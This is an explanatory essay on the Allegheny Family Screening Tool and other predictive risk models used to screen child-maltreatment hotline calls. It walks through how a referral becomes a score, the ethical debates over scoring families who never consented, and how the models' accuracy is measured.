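# AI judgments about people who never consented: the record of child-welfare screening

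## How a call about a child becomes a score

In the United States, state and county child-protection agencies look into reports of child abuse and neglect and, in the worst cases, go to court to take a child from home. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly one in three American children has some contact with this system by the age of 18. Contact begins with a report, called a referral, which is often a hotline call from a teacher, relative, nurse or neighbour. Agency staff then either screen the referral in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, which closes it without an investigation.

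Since 2016 a small number of agencies have given the staff who make this choice a predictive risk model, which uses past records to estimate how likely a later event is. The first was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. It began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. The county's hotline workers use the tool. The parents and children it assesses are third parties, and nobody asked for their consent.

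Most of what follows draws on Rittenhouse and colleagues' detailed description of how the county handles a referral. Two of the paper's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, belonged to the team that built the tool, according to Allegheny County's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Their involvement matters more for the paper's findings about the tool's effects than for its account of the procedure.

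### From the call to the screener

Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old boy comes to school hungry and in dirty clothes. He lives with his mother, his baby sister and an uncle who once spent time in the county jail. The family is invented, but the report follows the county's actual process.

The teacher is a mandated reporter, someone legally required to report suspected maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied neglect referrals made from January 2010 to September 2019. Schools made 13 percent of them, other agencies 22 percent, relatives 17 percent, law enforcement 12 percent, and callers who gave no name 12 or 13 percent. Self-reports made up 0.4 percent, so the process nearly always starts with someone else's account.

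State staff sort the report before the county sees it. If it alleges abuse as state law defines it, it becomes a Child Protective Services (CPS) referral, and the county must investigate. Most other reports, chiefly of neglect, become General Protective Services (GPS) referrals, which the county can choose whether to investigate. The report about the hungry boy is a GPS referral. The most common allegation in this group is inadequate physical care, which appears in 29 percent of referrals, followed by a caregiver's substance abuse in 21 or 22 percent. The software also scores abuse referrals, but the score plays no part in the decision on them.

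A county worker called a screener reads the allegation and looks up the family in the Allegheny County Data Warehouse, which links records from many public bodies. The screener can find earlier referrals, a child's past foster placements, the adults' arrest records and the family's dealings with other county systems.

Before August 2016, the screener made a recommendation at this point and a supervisor reviewed it. The county expected screeners to consult the records systematically, but gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and could not check whether they had looked. Screeners also didn't learn what later happened to the families they had sent for investigation or let go, so they had few chances to find out when they had been wrong.

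### What the screener sees

After reviewing the allegation and the history, the screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). For each child living in the home, the model estimates the risk that a court will order the child removed from home and placed in foster care within two years if the county screens the referral in. The software shows this risk as a score from 1, the lowest, to 20.

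The model uses records about everyone on the referral: the boy, his sister, his mother, his uncle, and any alleged perpetrator. These include records of past referrals, records from the courts, the jail and other county systems, and the child's birth record. Race is not an input.

The model predicts removal, but Allegheny County describes the score to the public as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". A court can remove a child who would have been safe at home, and a child can suffer harm that no official records. Removal is a proxy target, a recorded event that the model predicts in place of harm, the outcome that matters. The substitution is easy to miss because the score on the screen doesn't indicate it.

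The screener sees only the highest score among the children. If the boy scores 9 and the baby 18, the referral counts as an 18, although the teacher called about the boy. Other things equal, a larger household has more chances of producing a high number. The highest score and the children's ages together decide which of three displays appears. Rittenhouse and colleagues give these rules, noting that the county has changed the exact cutoffs over time:

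| Highest score and ages | What the screener sees | Default | Going against the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 17, with at least one child aged 16 or under | A high-risk notice, no number | Investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve closing the referral |
| Below 11, with no child under 12 | A low-risk notice, no number | Close | The screener may investigate without a supervisor's approval |
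| Any other combination | The number | None | Does not apply |

The tool pushes most firmly towards investigation. Staff need an extra approval to close a high-risk referral, but not to open a low-risk one. The low-risk notice also covered only about 4 percent of referrals at first, probably because a single child under 12 rules it out and many neglect referrals involve young children.

The high-risk notice makes investigation the default, but supervisors have the final say and can override it. Allegheny County says the tool is meant to "support, not replace" professional judgment. In the invented case, the baby's score of 18 triggers the notice, and an investigator will visit the family unless a supervisor agrees to close the referral.

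### What an investigation involves

The investigator works from a regional office and does not see the score. The investigator visits the home, talks to people who know the family, such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. State law allows 60 days from the report for the investigation. The investigator and a supervisor can open a case at any point, generally because they think the child's safety requires continuing involvement. An open case can bring monitoring by a social worker or services such as treatment, which may be voluntary or mandatory. A child can be removed during the investigation or after a case opens, but only if a court finds imminent and unresolved concerns about the child's safety and orders the removal.

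Rittenhouse and colleagues report that county staff screened in 44 percent of neglect referrals over the whole decade. At least one child went into foster care within three months in 9 percent of the screened-in referrals and in 5.4 percent of all neglect referrals. These figures imply that about 2 percent of screened-out referrals also preceded a removal within three months, presumably because somebody reported the family again or the county learned of a problem in another way.

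### Two ways to be wrong

These errors are like those of a smoke alarm, which produces a false positive when it goes off over burnt toast and a false negative when it fails to go off during a fire. Making the alarm more sensitive reduces false negatives but increases false positives. If the same alarm is installed in two blocks of flats and goes off more often in one, there is a disparity between them. More fires in that block might explain the disparity, but if it remains between flats with the same risk of fire, it is unwarranted.

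In child welfare, a false positive occurs when an agency investigates a family without need, and a false negative occurs when staff screen out a referral about a child in danger. A disparity is a difference between groups in how often agencies investigate or separate families. Before the AFST, Allegheny's staff made screening decisions without a score, and they screened in referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that a gap of 8.8 to 10.5 points remained between children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which would make most of the difference unwarranted.

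The people affected by errors in the score take no part in the teacher's call. If the boy is safe, an official will still come into his mother's home and question people at his school and her relatives, and she could lose her children. The baby's score set the default, although the call was not about her. The uncle's time in jail counted in a judgment about somebody else's children, and he may never find out.

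A false positive can lead to a child's unnecessary removal from home. Lance McCleve, who oversees youth safety and permanency at Idaho's child welfare agency, called foster care "traumatic for children" and "disruptive for families" in an interview for StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*. The article also cites a United Nations report that found that more than 75 percent of removals in the United States result from neglect allegations, and that many of those allegations stem from poverty, such as unstable housing, too little food or no access to a doctor.

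A false negative harms the child and can stay hidden for a long time. When staff close a referral, nobody visits the family, so the agency learns of its mistake only if someone calls again or the child turns up in hospital. Ladd (2026), in *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl*, reconstructs one such case. In November 2023, first responders found an eight-year-old girl who weighed 22 pounds (about 10 kilograms) and nearly died of neglect. A year earlier, someone had told the state that she had had infections and that nobody was bathing her properly, but staff screened the report out.

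### Screening without a score

Kentucky's staff made that decision without a predictive risk score, and their procedure is a useful baseline for judging the tools. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* traces how the state handles such reports. A legislative committee requested the study from its staff in December 2025 and adopted it in October 2026.

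A report must first meet acceptance criteria concerning the child's age, whether the state can locate the child, whether the accused person is a caretaker, and what type of maltreatment the caller alleges. Under its *C2.3 Acceptance Criteria*, the Kentucky Department for Community Based Services accepts a report about a non-caretaker only if it alleges human trafficking or female genital mutilation.

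Staff then fill in an intake form from Structured Decision Making, a branded set of assessment tools that child-protection workers complete by hand. At the pre-screening stage, a report can be screened out automatically or given a response short of an investigation. For the remaining reports, staff record the allegations and make a preliminary decision. A consultation stage follows before the final decision. A second part of the form determines how quickly the department must respond to the reports it accepts.

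Even screening "by people alone" involves a form, and the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission notes that Kentucky's form also generates automated recommendations. That form checks whether an allegation meets set criteria, while Allegheny's AFST estimates the likelihood of a later event from the records of everyone in the household.

The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission also lists common criticisms of the state's process. Critics say that the screening criteria are narrower than the statute, that the department does not link repeated reports about the same child, and that its screening fails to distinguish neglect from poverty. A model that uses past referrals would partly address the complaint about repeated reports. It would not by itself address the problem with poverty, and might make it worse if public records contain more information about poor families.

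*Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (Downs and Barbee, 2025) explains that Kentucky requires every adult to report suspected maltreatment and that the state received nearly 55,000 reports in 2024–2025. Downs and Barbee are concerned that schools report too many families. *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* (Ladd, 2026), the first part of the investigation that covered the Louisville girl, raises the opposite concern. It reports that staff screen out about half of all reports, and that every year dozens of children with an earlier screened-out report die or nearly die. These cases show that human screeners miss some children in grave danger. Calculating the screeners' error rate would require knowing what happened to the other screened-out children, and the cases don't show whether a score would have identified the right ones.

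Screening practice also differs widely between states. *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026), an online newsletter that uses federal data, reports that Missouri accepted 73.4 percent of its referrals in 2024, compared with 47.1 percent nationally. Laws and definitions vary, so the gap doesn't measure error, but one state could clearly accept a call that another would reject. The newsletter also reports that about one in six children in accepted reports nationally is a confirmed victim. The other five can't simply be counted as false positives, because some families go through an assessment that doesn't lead to a finding, and others needed help that findings don't record.

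### How far the tools have spread

As of August 2026, only a handful of agencies had adopted these models, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. A few others had tried such tools and dropped them. Safe and Stable Futures' *Recognize*, an advocacy sheet for the tools, lists Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania, three counties in Colorado, Los Angeles County, and Idaho. Not all of these places use the tools for hotline calls; Los Angeles County uses its model to help supervisors monitor investigations that have already begun.

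Idaho would be the first state to use such scores statewide. StateScoop reported in December 2025 that the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare planned a pilot in January and a statewide launch in March 2026, with risk scores at intake as one part of the system. Alex Adams, who ran the department before taking charge of the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), told Idaho Reports on 23 December that Idaho was already "the first state in the nation to go live". Safe and Stable Futures also describes the statewide model as deployed. The tool is therefore probably in use, though both statements come from its supporters. The department's own January 2026 announcement, *New data tools help children move to permanent homes sooner* (2026), describes a different tool, which uses AI to search old case files for 52 indicators to help children leave foster care sooner.

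Federal policy now favours wider use of predictive risk models. In its March 2026 issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), ACF urges states to build them into screening and assessment. ACF argues that the manual tools most agencies depend on take a long time to complete, invite human error and have "minimal predictive accuracy", while the automated models are more accurate, more consistent and take less staff time. It also recommends the models for overseeing investigations, monitoring children who stay at home and matching foster children with carers. ACF is more careful about outcomes, saying that trials and comparison studies indicate that the tools "have the potential" to improve safety and reduce disparities. In an internal report described in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), ACF adds that the models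 cannot replace a strong workforce and that agencies need feedback loops to check that the models work.

The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions for three-year pilots expected to start on 30 September 2026. The recipients are Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, and others will use them for foster placements or paperwork, StateScoop reports. Any other state can already claim federal funds for half of its qualifying costs. ACF intends the ten to serve as examples for "future replication" across the country, according to its grant notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026).

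When ACF (2026) announced the programme in May, it said the money would help agencies build models suited to local data, train staff, set up governance and quality checks, engage communities, and evaluate the results, but it did not list telling families that software had scored them.

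## Arguments about judging people who never agreed to it

Neither side of the debate about risk scoring claims that the families agreed to it. They disagree about whether the state needs that agreement when a child may be in danger, and about what could justify the scores without it. The invented referral about the hungry seven-year-old is a good test of the arguments because the boy, his baby sister, their mother and their uncle each stand to gain or lose something different.

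### The case for scoring

The argument for scoring starts with the children, who can't consent to a risk score or to living in a dangerous home. Their parents can't settle the question for them, because the parents may be the danger. A state that waited for parents' permission would fail the children who most need help. This is a strong argument for letting an agency investigate without consent, but it doesn't show that the agency should use a statistical model.

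Supporters add that someone has to decide what to do about the teacher's call, with or without a model. Screeners could already look up the uncle's time in jail, but they used such facts unevenly. The tool's developers write in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) that a father's recent criminal record might count in one child's referral and be ignored in another's. Allegheny County reports that before the tool, staff screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. A model probably ranked those cases. If so, the figures measure how often screeners departed from its estimates, which is evidence of error only to the extent that the estimates were right.

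Safe and Stable Futures argues that old reports, emergency-room visits and police calls can each look minor but together form an alarming pattern. If neighbours had reported the baby's household three times, a model would count all three reports even on a busy afternoon. A plain list of earlier reports might serve much the same purpose, so this argument supports better use of records more directly than it supports scores.

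### The analysis the county commissioned

Before launching the tool, the county asked Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley, to review the tool's ethics. The county calls their analysis independent, but the developers' report lists both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the contract. Their review is therefore better read as a careful argument by people close to the project than as an outside check.

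Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, concede that meaningful consent is difficult and perhaps impossible to obtain. People have no choice about birth and criminal records, and they may have to hand over other information to get services they can't do without. But they think scoring a family after a call is easier to defend than scoring every child at birth, because a call gives the county some reason to look at that family and limits how many families it looks at. They also argue that if staff are already allowed to read the records, the tool is a more effective way of doing something the law permits, though they add that this depends on whether a diligent screener could have found the same information.

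The teacher's call gives the county a reason to look into the boy's care. It gives a weaker reason to look into his uncle's past, and Dare and Gambrill want protocols for using information about people like the uncle. However, in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, because screeners could already see the data, the county had the right to use it, and only the same staff would see the result.

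The county is largely right about access, since hotline staff could already search records from child-protection, mental health, addiction and homelessness services. But the baby's score of 18 comes from comparing her household with thousands of others, and a screener could not have worked it out from her family's records alone. Permission to read the records doesn't settle whether the county may draw this new inference from them.

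Dare and Gambrill argue that a predictive model's errors should be compared with those of the alternatives, because every method makes errors. They hold that predictive models make fewer than manual tools or even very good professionals, and that a county creates its own ethical problem if it turns down "the most accurate risk prediction measure."

This argument depends on how accurate the model is, which the next section examines, and on what it predicts. A tool could be better than any screener at predicting removal and still be poor at finding children who are being hurt. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that predictive models must meet standards of justice as well as accuracy. The developers tested the model with and without race as an input, and the county's decision to leave race out supports this view. If accuracy always came first, the county would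 have to include race whenever that improved the predictions.

Dare and Gambrill also discuss racial disparities in the data, in which Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as White children to have contact with the child-welfare system. A policing model trained on biased stops will recommend more stops, but Dare and Gambrill think the AFST is different because a high score prompts a closer look at the family's situation and an offer of help. That distinction is fair if the visit works as they hope. But the same visit can lead to compulsory monitoring or the mother losing her children, and it leaves a record that may count against her next time.

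Their approval was conditional on trained staff, continuing checks, supportive and minimally intrusive interventions, and no cuts to child-protection resources. They also asked what good better prediction does if nothing effective follows, and compared this to diagnosing more asthma without treating it. The county replied that, at this stage, the "intervention" is the investigation. So the score leads to an investigation of the boy's case, and whether he gets enough to eat depends on what the agency does afterwards.

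### Evidence about this family, or about families like it

A common objection is that the state should base any investigation of a family on evidence about that family. JURIST's *Can Algorithms Respect Human Dignity?* (2026), a commentary mainly about criminal justice, argues that the state must judge people as "individuals rather than statistical probabilities".

This dispute is much older than the software. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces it through the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared expert judgment with statistical rules in 1954. Meehl quoted another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who denied that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending just because 80 percent of such delinquents do. Allport argued that the individual will either reoffend or not, for reasons of his own. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill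 answered that kind of argument by saying that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is useless too.

Meehl found that statistical rules nearly always did at least as well as experts. A later review of 136 comparisons found the rules better by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, and the experts clearly better in fewer than 6 percent. Recht thinks the way researchers score these comparisons makes this result almost inevitable.

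Suppose the records of 100 referrals look identical, and 20 of them end in removal. Anyone who relies only on the records must give all 100 the same probability, *p*. A standard measure, the Brier score, takes the squared gap between the prediction and what happened, counting removal as 1 and no removal as 0. The average is:

0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*²

A lower score is better, and the lowest possible score is 0.16, at *p* = 0.2. Someone who guessed 0.5 would score 0.25. If the future resembles the past, the best prediction is the group's past rate. Agreeing to judge predictions by their average success therefore almost settles the argument in favor of the statistical rule.

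An expert might still notice something the records lack. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. In the boy's case, the teacher might mention that the family's washing machine broke and the mother's wages came late. A screener could reasonably think this explained the dirty clothes and the hunger. Meehl would reply that someone should count how often screeners are right when they make such exceptions. Recht accepts the logic but points out that the people affected care more about their own case than about the average.

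Philosophers and lawyers have a parallel debate about statistical evidence in court. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, describes its standard example. Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard, and nothing distinguishes the innocent one. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet many people think a court should not convict any of them on that figure alone. They would accept eyewitness testimony, even from a witness who is wrong more than 1 percent of the time.

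One explanation, from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, is that good evidence is caused by what the accused did. Another, from David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, is that good evidence is "sensitive" to whether the accused is guilty. If the prisoner had been innocent, the witness would probably not have named him, but the statistics would have looked much the same. The three also worry that people have less reason to obey the law if a verdict depends on the group they belong to.

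The baby's score falls somewhere between eyewitness testimony and the statistical evidence in the prison yard case. Earlier referrals might reflect how her mother treats her children, so the score might have been lower if she were a safer mother. But the uncle's jail record would be the same however well the mother behaved.

Chiao doubts that the distinction can rule out algorithms. Judges generalise too, when they infer from a defendant's drug use or unemployment that he may not return to court. An eyewitness is useful only because eyewitnesses are usually reliable. Some legal questions are themselves about probability, such as whether a defendant on bail is likely to flee.

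Screening is closer to a bail decision than to a criminal trial. The screener decides whether the risk justifies a visit, and the visit then produces evidence about this particular family. This makes a score easier to defend at the hotline than in a court deciding whether to remove a child, but the score is still not a finding about the mother. Chiao gives the example of a test that catches 90 percent of true cases and clears 80 percent of the rest. If 100 people in 1,000 are true cases, the test flags 90 of them and 180 others, so two-thirds of the people it flags are false positives.

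### Whether a policy must be justifiable to each person

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen argues that the right to "be treated as an individual" allows the state to use statistics but requires it to justify its procedures to each person they affect. Good average results are not enough. She sets three conditions for using a fact to predict crime: people must be able to control that fact, they must know that the state uses it, and any unavoidable extra burden must bring greater benefits to the people who bear it.

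The boy's referral would have trouble meeting these conditions. The baby has no control over her birth record. The mother may have little control over who can afford to live where, and she doesn't know which facts raised the score. If the visit leads to useful help, she and the children may gain more than they lose, but the uncle probably gains nothing. But Jorgensen wrote about criminal law, and a defender of the AFST could reply that an investigation is meant to protect children, not to punish anyone. How far her conditions apply here depends on how much a child-protection investigation resembles a police one.

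Her argument resembles contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about when to ask whether someone could reject a policy. Some consider each person's prospects beforehand, when nobody knows who will be harmed, while others consider the complaint of the person who ends up harmed.

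A tool might cut needless investigations from 30 to 20 for every 100 referred families. If every family's risk falls equally, they all have reason to accept the tool beforehand. But the average would also be 20 percent if the risk rose from 30 to 35 percent for the half of families who rely on public services and fell to 5 percent for the rest. The first group would then have good reason to object before anyone had been investigated. So even on the more permissive view, the total number of errors isn't enough to decide whether the tool is acceptable.

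On the other view, the mother's complaint matters even if the tool lowered her risk, because officials questioned her relatives for nothing. But every policy harms someone, so her complaint must be weighed against that of a child whom a different policy would have left in danger. Severe injury to a child outweighs a needless visit, though it may not outweigh a needless removal. Someone who holds this view could therefore accept many mistaken visits if they were brief and considerate. The view also gives the county a reason to explain itself to the mother afterwards and correct her record.

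### The people who leave the most records

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studied the AFST for her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, argues that the tool wrongly treats poverty as a sign of danger. Families who use public services leave records in the county's data, while better-off families can pay for private care that leaves none. In *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families*, an excerpt from the book, county official Erin Dalton concedes, "We definitely oversample the poor," but adds that the data can still help protect children.

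Suppose the boy's mother once went to a county clinic for help with drinking, and the mother of a classmate went to a private one. Both did what a responsible parent should do, but only the boy's mother left a record that a screener or model could use. She gave her information to get treatment, and the county later used it to judge whether she was a danger to her children. If she had known this would happen, she might have stayed away, which would have been worse for her children too.

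The county replied in 2018 that Eubanks's account contained numerous inaccuracies. Its best answer to this criticism is that screeners could see the same records before 2016, so the bias was already there. That is true, but a model applies the bias to every referral, whereas a screener might never have opened the clinic's file. We need evidence to tell whether those records predict real danger or mostly official attention, and the answer could differ by type of record.

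Reuse can also spread. Dare and Gambrill had stressed the moral difference between scoring after a call and scoring at birth, but the county later developed a second model for Hello Baby, a programme for families with new babies. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) explains that the county commissioned two more ethics reviews. One of them, Veale's *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling* (2019), has separate sections on limiting the data and on "function creep", the gradual extension of a system beyond its original purpose.

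### *Against Predictive Optimization*

Four computer scientists and information scholars make the broadest argument against these tools in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). They define their target as any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes decisions about that person based on the prediction. The AFST is one of their eight case studies. They accept that a human may make the final decision, and say their criticism applies more strongly the more closely a system fits the definition.

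They make seven objections. The table applies each one to the boy's referral and gives a reply that a defender could make.

| Objection | In the boy's referral | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The score can't distinguish a family short of food from a violent one | The screener reads the allegation, and an investigator can find out |
| The recorded target differs from what matters | The model predicts removal, which can happen without maltreatment | Screeners can't observe maltreatment directly either |
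| The training data doesn't match the people scored | Families with private care leave fewer records | Screeners search the same records |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | In a separate study with thousands of facts about each child, complex models did about as well as simple ones | The tool only has to do better than the current method |
| Technical fixes can't remove group differences in error | If removal rates differ by race, a calibrated score can't give both groups equal false-positive rates | The same arithmetic applies to calibrated human judgments |
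| Proper appeals would use up the time saved | The mother can't correct a score she doesn't know about | The county could pay for appeals and keep the tool |
| People adapt to being measured | The mother may avoid services, and a hostile neighbour can add reports | Both problems existed before the tool |

Most of the replies are that human screening has the same problem. That weakens the objections as reasons to prefer human screening, but it doesn't show that the new system is acceptable. The sixth objection is harder to answer this way. Wang and colleagues cite a glitch that produced wrong AFST scores, which families had no way to discover or challenge.

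Wang and colleagues argue that because developers justify their systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, a system that doesn't deliver these lacks a minimum condition of legitimacy. They say the seven problems arise from steps that every such system shares, so new systems will probably have them too. In their view, developers should therefore have to show that their system avoids the problems, and critics shouldn't have to prove harm each time. They place the heaviest burden on systems that a public body uses to impose something serious on people who can't go elsewhere. The boy's family was in that position. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the narrower claim that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

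The paper examines eight cases, chosen because they were consequential and well documented from 47 possible examples found in 387 articles, reports and web pages. It reports evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases, but some of that evidence is circumstantial or comes from similar systems. The evidence also shows that the problems exist without measuring how large they are, so a small mismatch between removal and harm would count the same as a huge one.

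Wang and colleagues also discuss two defences of prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some policy problems need only a forecast, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain. This argument fits child welfare poorly, because an investigation can change what happens to the family. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang point out that bureaucratic rules, the usual alternative to prediction, often have vague goals and crude categories and are never tested. Wang and colleagues accept much of this criticism, but reply that officials could test their rules, and that the public can understand and debate simple categories more easily than a model.

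Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose questions about whether each predictive task is legitimate and each model suitable for it. This approach doesn't require a presumption against the whole category. With or without that presumption, a county may need to provide much the same evidence, and the main difference may be what it should do when that evidence is missing.

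Wang and colleagues also concede that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. Dare and Gambrill likewise want a comparison with the alternatives, but they start from the harm of continuing with human error and would adopt the more accurate tool. Wang and colleagues would wait for the county to prove its case, because they start from the state's power over the family.

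### The case for abolishing the system

Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, rejects the assumption in all of these arguments that there should be a child-protection agency. In *Torn Apart* (2022), she argues that the system polices poor and Black families more than it protects children, and that the country should abolish it and put resources into supporting families directly. On this view, a more accurate score makes a harmful institution more efficient. The boy needs food and clean clothes, and his family could get both without an investigation or a file.

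Wang and colleagues leave this kind of criticism out of their main argument because an individual official can't act on it. But they say that redesigning institutions to help families matters far more than improving the algorithm.

Roberts's argument is strongest for referrals like the boy's, where the problem may be a lack of money. It is weaker for a child like the Louisville girl who nearly died of neglect. Someone has to be able to enter a home like hers against the adults' wishes, and that person will need some way to decide which homes to enter. Abolition would therefore shrink the screening problem, perhaps greatly, but not remove it. Roberts's argument does reveal a limit in the county's analysis, since the county compared the tool only with the old way of screening and not with spending the same money on groceries or rent.

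### Actual, hypothetical and collective consent

Some of the disagreement comes from using "consent" for three different things. A person gives actual consent when someone explains a proposal and they agree to it. The boy's family never did. The mother's agreement at the clinic covered only her treatment, and if she had to sign to get help, her signature would be weak evidence that she freely accepted any other use of her records. Actual consent could justify optional services, such as a county offering to use her records to find her a parenting programme. It can't be the basis for hotline screening, because a parent who was hurting a child could refuse.

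Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to under fair conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient. It applies well to the baby, who can't speak for herself and would presumably want protection from serious harm, but less well to her mother, because the county could ask her and has chosen not to. A reasonable parent might accept a tool that reduced both missed danger and needless visits, but not one that shifted the needless visits onto families like hers. At most, hypothetical consent could justify a policy with good evidence about who is harmed by its errors, but it wouldn't show that this mother agreed to the policy.

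A community gives collective consent through its laws and elected officials. This consent can bind people who disagree, as it does with taxes, and it is the most plausible source of the agency's power to investigate. Jill Duerr Berrick, writing in Laris's *Child Welfare's Legitimacy Crisis* (2026), argues that this authority also depends on public confidence that interventions are justified and decisions are fair. She notes that the Supreme Court treats parents' relationship with their children as a fundamental right, which limits what a majority may impose on parents.

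Allegheny County held community meetings and published its evaluations, which made the process more open than the law alone would have. But a general law allowing investigations doesn't show that the public approved this model, and people can't properly approve it if they think it predicts harm when it actually predicts removal. The families it scores most often are also likely to have the least political influence. A legislature could come closer to real collective consent by openly debating the tool and specifying which records it may use, what it may predict and which decisions it may inform. That would permit scoring the teacher's call despite the mother's objection, but not using her clinic records for a later purpose that nobody had debated.

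## What tests on past records show about accuracy

Dare and Gambrill's defence of the tool depends on the claim that a statistical model predicts better than the alternatives. Developers test such claims on old referrals. They build the model without some of the records, use it to score the children in those records, and compare the scores with what happened to the children. The test puts no family at risk, but it can only check the model against recorded events.

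### From linked records to a score

Allegheny County replaced the first version of its tool at the end of 2018. According to the county's 2019 account of the second version, the developers began with 82,211 rows of data, each describing one child on one referral between April 2010 and July 2014. They added 451 facts to each row from child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. They then kept the 45,801 rows in which staff had screened the referral in, and recorded whether the child entered foster care within two years.

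A logistic regression turns such facts into a probability. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the facts about a child, and each *β* is the weight the model gives to one of them, the probability of removal is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₄₅₁*x*₄₅₁

A weight of 0.69, for example, doubles the odds of removal, which would raise a child's chance from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

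Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that best fit the past outcomes. With 451 overlapping facts, it can also fit coincidences that won't recur. The developers therefore used LASSO, a method that charges the model for every weight it uses. In a LASSO logistic regression, the computer looks for the weights that minimise:

−(1/*n*) Σ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + *λ* Σ |*β*ⱼ|

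Here *n* is the number of rows, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if child *i* entered foster care and 0 if not. The first part grows when the probabilities fit the outcomes badly. The second part, the penalty, adds up the sizes of the weights and multiplies the total by *λ*. A fact keeps a weight only if it improves the fit by more than the weight adds to the penalty. Otherwise its weight is exactly zero. A larger *λ* leaves fewer facts in the model, and in Allegheny 126 of the 451 remained.

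The model's predictors include the number of recent referrals, the mother's age when the child was born, whether Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) paid for the birth, and whether the call came in the morning. The invented uncle's old jail stay counts if the referral lists him as an alleged perpetrator. If it lists him only as another adult, the model uses whether he is in jail at the time of the call. Including the time of the call doesn't mean that morning calls put children in danger. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services warned that even researchers can't interpret the first version's list of weights, because a strong predictor may drop out when another variable carries the same information.

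The last step is to sort the children by probability and cut the list into twenty equal bands. A score of 20 means a child is in the top 5 percent, and the baby's 18 puts her between the 85th and 90th percentiles. The three highest bands hold 15 percent of children, but the high-risk notice appears on about 24 percent of referrals, mainly because one high-scoring child on a referral is enough to trigger it.

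*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a similar model that some of the same developers built for a large Colorado county. It is also a LASSO logistic regression that predicts removal within two years and sorts children into twenty bands. The developers built it from about 500,000 child-referrals across the state, with fewer kinds of records about each family.

### How well the models rank children

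The usual measure of these models is the AUC, which is 0.76 for the Colorado model. Given a random child who entered foster care within two years and a random child who didn't, the model will give the first child the higher predicted risk about 76 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks children, so 0.76 doesn't mean that the model is right about 76 percent of them. An agency still has to decide how far down the list to investigate.

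Allegheny's figures have changed several times:

| Model | AUC for removal |
|---|---|
| Allegheny, first version, as first reported | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Allegheny, first version, corrected | 0.70 |
| Allegheny, second version, published in 2019 | 0.76 |
| Allegheny, internal county report of 2019 | 0.72 |
| Colorado | 0.76 |

The first figure was too high because the developers had divided the records child by child. Some children in the test data had a brother or sister in the data used to build the model. Siblings share their parents' records and are often removed from home together, so the data used to build the model in effect contained some of the test answers. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives the corrected figure. For the second version, the developers kept all the children on a referral in the same part of the data.

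Grimon and Mills cite the internal report for the 0.72 figure and conclude that the Colorado model ranks children slightly better than Allegheny's. The two models rank children equally well according to the published figure. The 2019 figures may describe different versions or samples, and the difference between them matters little.

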